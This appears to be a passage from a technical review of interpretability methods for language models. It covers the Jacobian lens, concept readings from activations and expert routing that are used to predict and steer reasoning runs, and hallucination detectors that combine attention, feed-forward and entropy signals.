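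$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(x^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, N_{\mathrm{final}}(J_\ell\, x^\ell))$$

where $L$ is the last layer. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Mars" and (0, 1) for "the". A middle layer stores Mars along (0, 1), and later layers swap the two coordinates. For the state (0.2, 3), the logit lens scores "Mars" at 0.2 and "the" at 3. The Jacobian lens swaps the coordinates first, giving (3, 0.2), so "Mars" ranks first. The Jacobian lens corrects for the kind of rotation that nostalgebraist worried about, provided that later layers apply much the same rotation in every text. If the rotation varies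 between texts, averaging over them blurs the correction.

The Jacobian lens also accounts for effects on later tokens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", but a lens that predicts only the next token can easily miss this because the next token is "plays". When Gurnee and colleagues tested different versions of the Jacobian lens, those restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Nanda concludes that most of the measured improvement comes from including later tokens.

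Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on prompts that require the model to infer a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to infer "Mars" before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until about 58% of the way through the layers, while the tuned lens already showed "red" at 38%. Across six sets of such prompts, the Jacobian lens found the unstated concept most reliably. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on four.

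### What replicates on other models

On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at matching the model's own next-token prediction. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis posted on LessWrong, traces this to a few directions that the fitted matrix amplifies about ten times as much as the rest, which favour grammar and punctuation. Replacing $J$ with $J + \lambda I$ fixed the problem. At layer 12, the score rose above the logit lens's, 0.294 to 0.275. But since

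$$(J + \lambda I)\,x = Jx + \lambda x$$

the repair works by mixing the logit lens back in. The analysis covers one small model and one measure, with samples as small as 32.

This result is more consistent with the findings of Gurnee and colleagues than it may seem. They found the same weakness in Claude, where the Jacobian lens agreed least with the next-token prediction through most of the network. They don't regard this as a defect, because they didn't design the lens to anticipate the output. Replicating their main claim requires looking for hidden concepts.

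*JLence*, an independent reproduction on four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first and "France" just behind it by layer 25, while the logit lens found "Paris" only at layer 31. The smaller models showed the same order. How often each lens matched the model's next-token prediction depended on model size. The logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but at layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter one, the Jacobian lens matched the prediction 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%.

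Other claims have held up less well. Gurnee and colleagues report that suppressing the content the lens reads harms complex reasoning but leaves the model fluent. In *JLence*, removing 40 directions the lens reads from Gemma-2-9b lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for removing 40 random directions. The reproduction used a simpler removal method and much smaller models, so it doesn't settle the question for Claude. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda reproduced the results with multilingual prompts and typos but not those with poetry and arithmetic, and thinks experimenter error or the weaker model could explain the failures.

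The lens also reads only single tokens, so it can show "black" when the model represents "black hole", an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026). Averaging over texts also limits what it can read. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) applied the lens to words at their own positions in Gemma-3-4B. The lens ranked country names first or second from layer 1 on, but at layer 4 it ranked words from antonym and translation tasks only about 200th. Words with more dictionary senses did worse. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the average keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts.

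### From 201,088 directions to 64 readings

The Jacobian lens returns one score per vocabulary token, which is too many to follow through thousands of tokens of reasoning. Chen and colleagues reduce them to 64 for gpt-oss-20b as follows:

1. They take one direction per vocabulary token, the rows of $W_U J_\ell$ at layer 20 of 24, and scale each to length 1.
2. They collect 400 states from the model's own solutions to 24 competition problems.
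3. They approximate each state as a sum of 25 of these directions with positive weights, add up each direction's weights over the 400 states, and keep the 512 directions with the highest totals.
4. Starting from the highest total, they put a direction into an existing group if its cosine with the group's first member exceeds 0.7, and otherwise start a new group. They keep the first 64 groups.
5. The weighted average of each group's directions, scaled to length 1, becomes an axis.

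None of these steps uses information about which answers were correct. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the third step gave poor candidates, Chen and colleagues instead kept the 400 tokens that appeared most often in the lens's top 20.

The reading of a state $x$ is

$$\mathrm{J64}(x) = A^{+}(x - \mu)$$

where the columns of $A$ are the axes, $\mu$ is the average state over four neutral sentences, and $A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. It returns the 64 amounts that, multiplied by their axes and added up, come as close as possible to $x - \mu$. A plain dot product would count overlapping axes twice. Take the axes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and suppose that $x - \mu$ is exactly (1, 0). The dot products are 1 and 0.6, which suggests that both concepts are present. The pseudo-inverse gives 1 and 0.

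Layer 20 is 83% of the way through the model, where the Jacobian lens has less of an advantage over the logit lens. In Claude, the two lenses' readings converge over roughly the last third of the layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that the lenses were almost indistinguishable from 64% of the model's depth onward at one position in Minerva-7B, although they still gave different results on a few prompts. Building the 64 axes from the logit lens at the same layer would show how much J64 depends on the Jacobian lens.

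Chen and colleagues named the axes afterwards, from the vocabulary tokens nearest to each one. Only 16 of the 64 names passed a check that the reading rises sharply where a related word appears in the text. Another 19 are based only on the nearby vocabulary, because the related words rarely occur in the text. For 3 axes, the obvious name didn't fit the text, so they changed it. The remaining 26 axes mark things like digits, non-English text or a change of style rather than reasoning concepts.

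Chen and colleagues stress that J64 does not just repeat the written words. When an axis has a high reading, none of its related words appear within eight tokens 99.6% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the related words occur at most 0.7 times per thousand tokens. If they were scattered at random, at least about 98.8% of 17-token windows would contain none. A better check is how a related word changes the readings. On average, it raises its own axis by 1.30 standard deviations and lowers the others by 0.07.

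### Posture, strain and the comparison with text

To describe a whole run, Chen and colleagues average each reading over all its tokens. Their data are 120 questions from four mathematics competitions, with up to 64 runs per question. gpt-oss has three effort settings (Low, Medium and High) that make it reason for longer without changing its weights. From the averaged and standardised readings, they construct two summary scores:

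$$\text{posture} = \overline{z}_{\text{case-splitting}} - \overline{z}_{\text{arithmetic}}, \qquad \text{strain} = z_{\text{problem}} - z_{\text{requirement}}$$

Posture compares the average of three axes about working through cases with the average of six about arithmetic. It rises from −0.51 at Low effort to −0.02 at Medium and 0.53 at High. Strain compares an axis about perceiving a problem with one about its requirements. It barely changes with effort, but it has a correlation of 0.41 to 0.46 with how often the model fails the question. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effort asked of a model and the difficulty of the problem appear separately in the model's internal state.

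They chose the axes for both scores using half of the questions. On the other half, strain's correlation with difficulty was lower, at 0.28 to 0.35. Some drop is expected after choosing among thousands of possible pairs of axes, and the lower figures are the better estimate. Posture may partly reflect the length of the reasoning, which the effort setting changes directly.

Chen and colleagues next test whether J64 contains information about success that the written text doesn't. They describe each run's text by how often it uses each of 3,000 common tokens, then train a classifier to predict whether the run will deliver a correct answer. They compare only runs on the same question, so knowing which questions are hard doesn't help. The table gives AUCs on held-out questions for gpt-oss-20b.

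| Effort | Token counts | Token counts and J64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.584 | 0.718 | 0.135 |
| Medium | 0.586 | 0.715 | 0.129 |
| High | 0.730 | 0.827 | 0.096 |

The gains are substantial, but the baseline uses only token counts, which ignore word order. A model given the full solution could detect a wrong step, which token counts can't show. Chen and colleagues leave such baselines to future work.

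At High effort, much of the gain probably comes from recognising runs that never finish. Only 59% of High-effort runs end before the length limit, and 96.2% of those are correct, so about 95% of failures are unfinished runs. When Chen and colleagues instead scored the runs by what they call the finished-answer convention, the High-effort gain was no longer clearly above zero, but the gains at Low and Medium remained.

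In the larger gpt-oss-120b, J64 alone reached an AUC of 0.761 to 0.865, compared with 0.585 to 0.722 for token counts. Combining the two improved on token counts by at most 0.004, so the joint representation did worse than J64 alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the 3,000 text features dominating the 64 readings when the classifier fits both. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model had the same imbalance and still showed a gain.

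The named axes also predict no better than unnamed ones. Chen and colleagues replaced J64 with the first 64 principal components of the same states. When they used each set to pick the best run for a question, the principal components did 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points better, though the differences could be chance. Using both sets together gave no clear improvement. J64's advantage is therefore that its axes are easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues counted 51 of them as highly readable, compared with 32 of the principal components.

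### Estimating the readings from routing

R64 estimates the 64 readings from expert routing alone. For gpt-oss-20b, Chen and colleagues use layers 12, 16 and 20. They divide each expert's total gate weight over a run by the number of tokens:

$$u_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{\ell,i,t}$$

An expert's usage is its average gate weight over a run of tokens. If its weights over four tokens are 0.48, 0, 0.32 and 0, its usage is 0.20. Three layers of 32 experts give 96 usage values, and adding the average entropy of the gate weights in each layer brings the total to 99. For models with 128 experts per layer, the total is 387. Unlike an expert path, this summary includes every chosen expert but discards the order in which tokens used them.

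Ridge regression then maps usage to the readings. It finds the matrix $B$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{runs}} \|\mathrm{J64} - B^\top u\|^2 + \lambda \|B\|^2$$

where the second term keeps the weights small so that the fit carries over to new questions. On held-out questions, the median correlation between an axis's true and estimated values was 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the model and effort setting. Randomly reassigning the routing records among runs reduced it to about 0.

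The correlation is much lower for single tokens, at 0.42 to 0.48. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, so one token's routing explains roughly a fifth of the variance in a typical reading, compared with 48% to 75% for a whole run. Averaging over thousands of tokens removes much of the noise and brings out lasting differences between questions. Those differences don't fully explain the correlation, which was still 0.72 to 0.80 on gpt-oss-120b after Chen and colleagues subtracted each question's average.

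Some correlation is expected because the lens and the router read almost the same state. Chen and colleagues found that a single layer's routing was enough for the reconstruction to work.

They also looked for groups of experts used together at single tokens in layer 20. A factorisation gave eight groups, and they matched each one to the axis it correlated with most strongly. One group was most active around "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively", words the model uses when it abandons a line of reasoning. This group correlated at 0.59 with an axis that Chen and colleagues call drift. Such names can be uncertain. The vocabulary nearest to the drift axis is Bengali and other non-English text, and the link to changing course comes from the words the experts respond to, so here the routing helped to interpret the lens reading.

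### How much the two readouts overlap

J64 and routing could agree simply because both reflect the words in the answer and its length. Chen and colleagues test this by residualisation, which means predicting one quantity from known influences and studying only what is left. They first predict J64 from the run's token counts, compressed to 300 numbers, and from its length. They subtract this prediction and ask how much of the remainder routing can explain:

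$$e = \mathrm{J64} - \widehat{\mathrm{J64}}(\text{words, length}), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (e - \hat e)^2}{\sum (e - \bar e)^2}$$

Here $\hat e$ is the estimate of $e$ from routing, and $\bar e$ is its average. On held-out questions, $R^2$ was 0.082 at Low effort and 0.085 at Medium.

Some of this could still reflect the question, since runs on the same geometry problem have similar routing and similar readings. Chen and colleagues therefore swapped routing records between runs on the same question. This sibling permutation keeps all the routing's information about the question but breaks its connection to the particular run. $R^2$ fell to 0.015 at Low effort and 0.011 at Medium, so about 7% of the remaining variance is specific to the run.

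The result shows that routing and J64 share something beyond word counts, length and the question, but this shared part appears small. Routing explained about half of a typical reading before the subtraction, and less than a tenth of what was left afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two fractions have different denominators.

It also has two possible explanations. Both readouts may respond to the text the model is writing, such as algebraic symbols, or the words may result from the same internal process that the readouts measure. In the second case, subtracting the words' effect also removes part of that process. The remaining 7% is uncertain as well, because token counts omit word order, which could affect both readouts.

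### A translation between readouts

Chen and colleagues fit R64, a fixed linear function of the 99 routing numbers, to imitate J64. R64 keeps only the part of the routing that helps predict J64, and expresses it in the lens's vocabulary. Agreement between the two therefore isn't independent confirmation that the model is, say, cautious.

On gpt-oss-20b, R64 predicted success almost as well as J64. It raised the AUC over token counts by 0.128, 0.129 and 0.093 at the three effort settings, which is 95% to 100% of J64's gain. The large part of J64 that isn't recovered from routing must therefore add almost nothing to this prediction. Translating routing into named concepts makes it easier to interpret but no more predictive, since choosing runs directly from the raw routing numbers worked about as well as choosing them from R64, with an average difference of 0.1 percentage points.

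To test whether the readouts complement each other, one could add the 99 raw routing numbers to J64 and compare the AUC with that of J64 alone. A higher AUC would mean that routing contains information about success that the lens misses. R64 is the wrong input for this test because its training favours what J64 already contains.

R64 is easier to obtain with Chen and colleagues' software, which records routing as the model generates text but doesn't expose the activations. Computing J64 there requires running the finished text through the model again. With software that gives direct access to the activations, there is little difference. Reading J64 added 0.09 milliseconds to the roughly 38 milliseconds needed to generate each token, and recording the gate weights added 0.07.

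### Choosing and stopping runs

Chen and colleagues used both readouts to choose one of 64 runs on a question. They trained each selector on one competition and tested it on the other three. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The gpt-oss columns average the three effort settings.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B Thinking | Qwen3-30B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
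| Random run | 57.5 | 68.4 | 78.8 | 60.9 |
| Token counts | 58.2 | 72.1 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| J64 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 65.6 |
| R64 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 87.2 | 64.7 |
| Most common answer | 71.7 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| Most common answer, votes weighted by R64 | 72.1 | 80.8 | 91.1 | 73.1 |

Both readouts beat a random choice in every column, but token counts matched or beat R64 in three of the four. Taking the most common answer did far better than any of these methods, and weighting the votes by R64 added 0.3 to 2.3 points. On the 223 cases where the most common answer was wrong, J64 picked a correct run 17.0% of the time and R64 14.1%, compared with 12.3% for token counts and 8.7% for a random choice. These cases can't be identified in advance, so the result only shows that the readouts and voting fail on different cases.

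This is also the only experiment that goes beyond competition mathematics. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, J64 improved on a random choice by 4.6 points and R64 by 4.3, averaged over five settings. Token counts improved on it by 1.8 points, which could be chance. The advantage of J64 over token counts was not clear in any single setting.

Another experiment stops unpromising runs early and starts again. After every 256 tokens, a classifier gives the latest window a risk score $s_t$ based on J64 or R64. A running total accumulates the risk above a typical level $\kappa$:

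$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - \kappa)$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and risk scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the running total after each window is 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.7. If the threshold is 0.5, the controller stops the run after the fourth window. It usually takes several bad windows in a row to stop a run.

Restarting can help even if the scores are useless, because it gives the model another attempt. The control therefore swaps whole sequences of scores between runs on the same question, so it restarts about as often but its scores no longer indicate which run is failing. On gpt-oss-20b at High effort, J64 beat this control by 1.3 points with a budget of 1.2 runs and by 5.9 points with a budget of two runs. R64 beat it by 2.2 to 3.2 points. On Qwen, both gained 0.9 to 1.7 points.

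The readouts thus contain information about the particular run before it ends. Nearly all failures at High effort are unfinished runs, so the controller may mostly detect stalled runs rather than wrong reasoning. Chen and colleagues simulated the restarts from stored runs and have not yet tested the method in a live system.

### Editing the router

The selection and stopping experiments show that the readings predict outcomes. To test for causes, Chen and colleagues changed the router scores of chosen experts while gpt-oss-20b was solving problems. In one study, they favoured experts whose outputs push the state towards the case-splitting axes. Accuracy fell from 38.1% to 0%, and 98% of runs reached the length limit.

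A sham edit of the same strength, applied to unrelated experts, reduced accuracy just as much, but the runs failed differently. With the targeted edit, the model went through long lists of numbered cases, up to 100 in one run. None of the 160 sham runs contained a case heading, and 7 of the 160 unedited runs contained between one and five. The drop in accuracy therefore gives no information about the axis, but the lists of cases are good evidence that the name describes something the experts influence.

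In the other study, Chen and colleagues started from routing statistics and found five experts that the model used more in incorrect runs than in correct ones, mostly in the middle of the reasoning. They interpreted the outputs of one expert, in layer 20, as a tendency to dwell on a problem's requirements without carrying out the necessary operation. Suppressing all five experts shortened runs by 46 tokens on average, while the sham edit lengthened them by 48.

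Suppression had a small effect on accuracy. On twelve problems with 16 runs each, the model gave 78 correct answers with suppression, 73 without an edit and 69 with the sham edit. In one geometry problem, the model with suppression switched from guessing a number to deriving it exactly and got the right answer, but it also solved that problem in 2 of 16 runs with the sham edit. Only the layer-20 expert had the hovering profile, so the change can't be confidently attributed to that concept.

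The experts that matter in these edits are not the ones R64 weights most heavily. One expert's output pushed consistently along the hovering axis in all five sets of texts Chen and colleagues checked, yet it ranked 80th of 96 by its weight in R64's estimate of that axis. The edits targeted none of the five experts with the largest weights. R64's weights identify experts whose use accompanies a reading, so they are a poor guide to which experts produce it.

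## Attention and vocabulary readouts joined to judge single tokens

Detecting unsupported text is a cleaner test of joint representations than finding clusters without labels, because each token, sentence or answer has a label. Researchers can train one classifier on a single readout and another on several, then compare the classifiers on new examples. The usual setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model. The model may still write something that the documents don't support, which researchers call a hallucination, a word they also use for factual errors made without any documents.

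A combination of readouts can beat an older detector even when one of the readouts would beat it alone. Comparing the combination with its best single readout shows whether combining them helps.

### A score for the documents and a score for stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a model's attention heads fetch information from the documents and its feed-forward blocks supply knowledge stored in the weights. The paper defines one score for each source.

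The external context score compares the current token with the document tokens that a head attends to most. If $S$ is the 10% of document tokens with the largest weights in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the score at position $t$ is

$$E_t^{\ell,h} = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} x_s^{L},\; x_t^{L}\Big)$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The parametric knowledge score applies the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward block and measures how far the prediction moved:

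$$P_t^{\ell} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\mathrm{lens}(x_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell}),\; \mathrm{lens}(x_t^{\ell})\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of two distributions $p$ and $q$ compares each with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for distributions with no token in common.

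Suppose a 20-token document describes a novel in which the capital of Peru is Cusco. Asked about the novel, the model writes "The capital of Peru is Lima". The model predicts the wrong word at "is", so that is the position to examine. One head's top 10% consists of two document tokens, with final states (2, 1) and (4, −1), which average to (3, 0). If the final state at "is" is (3, 4), the context score is 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.6.

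Suppose the lens gives "Cusco" 0.7 and "Lima" 0.3 before a late feed-forward block, and 0.2 and 0.8 after it. The average distribution is 0.45 and 0.55, and the parametric score is 0.13. The block has replaced the document's answer with the stored one, as the theory predicts. But the JSD is symmetric, so a block that moved the prediction from "Lima" back to "Cusco" would also score 0.13. The score also doesn't show where the information came from.

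Sun and colleagues averaged both scores over each answer that Llama-2-7B-chat gave in RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels for hallucinations. The context score was higher on supported answers for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and the parametric score was higher on hallucinated answers in the later layers. They also added noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy text and amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Both changes affected the probability of supported answers more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that the components matter for supported answers, but not that they cause the model's hallucinations.

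### The scores as features for a classifier

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed both scores for whole sentences, using the small model Qwen3-0.6b. For each head, they found the document passage that each answer sentence attended to most, then compared the passage and the sentence using a separate text encoder. They averaged the parametric score over the sentence's tokens. The model has 28 layers of 16 heads, so each sentence has 448 context scores and 28 parametric scores. After removing near-duplicates, they kept 341 of these 476 scores and trained a classifier on sentences from answers about financial reports.

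An answer counts as hallucinated if the classifier flags any of its sentences. The table gives F1 scores for answers by Qwen3-0.6b itself and by GPT-4.1 mini. RAGAS, TruLens and RefChecker are detection tools that here rely on the much larger GPT-4.1.

| Detector | Qwen3-0.6b's answers | GPT-4.1 mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6b, asked for a verdict | 0.315 | 0.448 |
| TruLens | 0.673 | 0.650 |
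| RefChecker | 0.759 | 0.206 |
| RAGAS | 0.777 | 0.762 |
| GPT-5, asked for a verdict | 0.844 | 0.769 |
| Both ReDeEP scores | 0.747 | 0.754 |

The improvement over Qwen3-0.6b's own verdicts is large, but that baseline is weak, since the model caught only 20% of the hallucinations in its own answers. Tan and colleagues did not test either score alone, so their results don't show that joining the two helps. The text encoder may also account for much of the context scores' usefulness, since the model's attention only selects which passage the encoder compares with the sentence. A useful control would ignore the model's internals and take the highest similarity between the sentence and any passage.

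The scores in the second column come from Qwen3-0.6b reading answers that GPT-4.1 mini wrote. They can't describe how GPT-4.1 mini made its mistakes, but the detector still works about equally well. This kind of transfer between models has limits. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested ReDeEP on a benchmark with long documents, and its results suggest that the parametric score from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model is less informative on text that other models wrote.

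### When the score tracks the task

A detector can also learn which kinds of task tend to produce hallucinations. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate was 86% when turning structured data into prose, 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. They also found that a rule flagging every answer from the data task and no others had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP.

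A small calculation shows how this happens. Take 100 answers from a task with a 90% hallucination rate and 100 from a task with a 30% rate, and give every answer from the first task a score of 1 and every answer from the second a score of 0. Of the hallucinated answers, 75% score 1, and of the supported answers, 87.5% score 0. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

$$0.75 \times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875) = 0.81$$

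even though the score can't distinguish any two answers to the same task.

Within single tasks, ReDeEP did much worse. Its AUC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on the data task, where it ranked answers in the wrong direction. A linear probe on the full activations reached 0.69, 0.64 and 0.66, so the two joined scores did not beat a simple classifier on this dataset. ReDeEP also needed tuning for each dataset. Its AUC on a second dataset, Dolly, was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly but 0.50, which is chance, with settings chosen on RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues found that the other detectors they tested, including the linear probe, also fell to near chance when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

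Tan and colleagues avoided this shortcut by using a single task, but subtler ones remain possible. For example, a sentence that calculates a growth rate is probably less similar to any source passage, and more likely to be wrong, than one that repeats a figure.

*LUMINA* (2025) objects more generally that, although scores of this kind correlate with hallucination, nobody had validated them as measures of how much a model uses its documents or its stored knowledge. Work on citations gives a reason to take this objection seriously. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined the single digit with which a model cites a numbered source and computed four scores at that token: the similarity between the token's state and the document tokens each head attends to, the attention it puts on the first token of the text, the length of the feed-forward output vector, and the cosine between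 the attention and feed-forward outputs.

Correct citations had stronger feed-forward outputs, whereas Sun and colleagues had associated feed-forward activity with hallucination. Both findings can be true, because an output vector can be long without shifting the vocabulary prediction much, and choosing a source number is an unusual task. But feed-forward activity can't always be a sign that stored knowledge has overridden the documents.

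The fourth score is more strictly joint than the ReDeEP features because it depends on both the attention output and the feed-forward output. Its relation to correct citations also changed between models. Correct citations went with attention and feed-forward outputs that pointed the same way in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but with outputs closer to right angles in an 8-billion-parameter one. Dassen and colleagues report an AUC up to 37.5% higher than that of earlier detectors. This figure doesn't measure the gain over the best of the four scores, and it is based on only 301 labelled citations for the smaller model and 572 for the larger.

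### One entropy per layer

ReDeEP's parametric score compares two vocabulary distributions. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, instead reduce the distribution at each layer to its entropy:

$$H_t^{\ell} = -\sum_v \mathrm{lens}(x_t^{\ell})_v \,\ln \mathrm{lens}(x_t^{\ell})_v$$

The values for all layers form the token's entropy profile. The profile doesn't depend on which tokens are likely, so it meets one requirement for a description of processing. But this also means that a layer that assigns nearly all probability to "Cusco" has about the same entropy as one that assigns nearly all to "Lima".

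Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as the model adding candidate tokens, and a fall as the model eliminating some. In four models, changes in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the number of tokens needed to make up 60% of the probability.

The researchers also tested whether profiles differ between tasks by joining the profiles of all the tokens in an output and using a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell apart three tasks: continuing a story, counting its words and naming its main subject. The AUC was 0.95 to 0.98 in six models. This test classifies whole outputs rather than single tokens, and the result may reveal little about processing, because a word count and a story continuation probably have different entropies however the model produces them. The researchers scrambled the words of some stories to rule out cues in the input, but that doesn't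 remove the differences between the outputs.

In a more informative experiment, Ali and colleagues skipped the layers with the largest rises or the largest falls in entropy while the models answered multiple-choice exam questions. In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Skipping rises also did more harm than skipping falls in three of the four Gemma models, but it did less harm in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The depth of the skipped layers may explain part of this. Llama's entropy starts low and then climbs to a long plateau, so its largest rise probably comes early, and every later layer depends on what the early layers write. Ali and colleagues compared the effect with that of skipping random layers, which on average lie deeper, so the comparison doesn't control for depth.

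### Three entropies per layer

Attention and the feed-forward block can differ in ways that a layer's total state doesn't show. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes three entropies per layer. It applies the lens to the residual stream $x^{\ell}$, as before, and separately to the attention output $a^{\ell}$ and the feed-forward output $m^{\ell}$. A 32-layer model gives 96 numbers, which a small neural network uses to classify an answer as correct or hallucinated.

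The lens normalises its input before the separate entropies are computed, so a tiny attention output and a large one in the same direction get about the same entropy, although only the large one can substantially change the prediction. Yang and colleagues therefore treat these readings as preferences of a single component, not as predictions of the model.

They tested three models on four question-answering benchmarks: HaluEval, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Their main comparison is with ICR Probe, an earlier detector that summarizes how the residual stream changes at each layer as a single number. The table shows AUCs averaged over the four benchmarks.

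| Measurements | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.788 |
| Residual stream only | 0.874 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.868 |
| Residual stream and feed-forward output | 0.902 | 0.871 | 0.905 | 0.893 |
| Residual stream and attention output | 0.914 | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.897 |
| All three | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.915 | 0.909 |

The full set of readouts scores 0.121 higher than ICR Probe, but about two thirds of that gain comes from the residual stream alone. Joining the other two readouts adds 0.041. Dropping the attention entropies from the full set lowers the score by 0.017, and dropping the feed-forward entropies lowers it by 0.012. The full set was best in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so the gain from joining is small but consistent. Yang and colleagues never dropped the residual stream or tested either of the other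 readouts alone, so one of those might have done better than the residual stream's 0.868.

The gain doesn't come only from having more numbers. With a linear classifier, repeating the residual entropies three times changed nothing, while using the three different sets of entropies raised the average AUC from 0.814 to 0.878. In a separate test, compressing the three sets to as many numbers as the residual stream provides kept most of the advantage. This is probably the best evidence in this area that a joint description contains something its parts don't, though the reservation about the untested parts still applies.

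The evidence about why models hallucinate is weaker. Yang and colleagues suggest that in a hallucinated answer, attention and the feed-forward block promote different continuations. If so, measuring their disagreement directly should improve detection. But when they added the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two readouts at every layer, the AUC rose by only 0.001 on average. The entropies may already reflect the disagreement, or it may not matter much.

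The most informative depth also varied widely. For Qwen2.5-7B, the residual entropy separated correct from hallucinated answers best at layer 4 on SQuAD2.0 and at layer 27, the last, on TriviaQA. For Gemma-2-9B, the best layer was 1 on HaluEval and 40 on TriviaQA. If a single mode of processing were behind all hallucinations, the best layers would probably be closer together. The researchers also pass each answer through the model as given text, and take the labels for HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 from the datasets. High entropy may therefore show that the model assigns low probability to a wrong answer in its input, rather than that a fault led the model to produce one.

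TriLens transferred well between benchmarks. When trained on one and tested on another, it averaged an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.738 for ICR Probe. That is much better transfer than Dubanowska and colleagues found for other detectors, though all four benchmarks here use short-answer questions, with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers.

### All layers at full width

Entropies keep very little of the information in each layer, so the full activations of all layers might do better. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) represented a whole answer by the state of its last token at every layer. They compressed each state to 128 numbers and trained a small transformer to process the states as a sequence.

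Averaged over three tasks, the cross-layer probe's AUC was only 0.001 to 0.016 above that of the best probe on the last layer alone, depending on the model. Simpler signals did better on two of the five models: the output of one attention head on Gemma-2B, and the uncertainty of the generated text on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-7B, joining the compressed layers end to end worked slightly better than using a transformer (0.827 against 0.820 on TriviaQA, and 0.870 against 0.866 on Natural Questions). When Suresh and colleagues trained both designs on other questions and tested them on questions about cities, both stayed below 0.58.

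One likely reason is that the last layer's state already contains much of what earlier layers wrote. TriLens separates contributions that the residual stream mixes together, which may be why its extra readouts add more than extra layers do. The experiments use different models and data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Attention as a graph

Each detector so far turns a token or an answer into a fixed-length list, which for attention means summarising the weights. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, summarise each token with three numbers per head: how much attention it receives from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how evenly the token's own attention is spread. They trained a classifier on these numbers to mark hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth.

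The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. On summaries, the best version with all three features had an F1 of 0.445, compared with 0.409 for the best version with received attention alone. Lookback Lens, an earlier detector that measures how much attention goes to the supplied text and how much to the answer so far, had an F1 of 0 because hallucinated tokens are rare and it had learned to flag nothing. On the data task, the scores were 0.553 for all three features, 0.542 for received attention alone and at most 0.006 for Lookback Lens. Combining the features therefore raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.04 over the best single feature tested, and the much larger gain over Lookback Lens is little evidence that combining them helps.

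The attention a token receives also can't help cause that token, because it comes from tokens written afterwards. It may still be a good sign of a hallucination, for example if later tokens tend to attend little to an unsupported detail.

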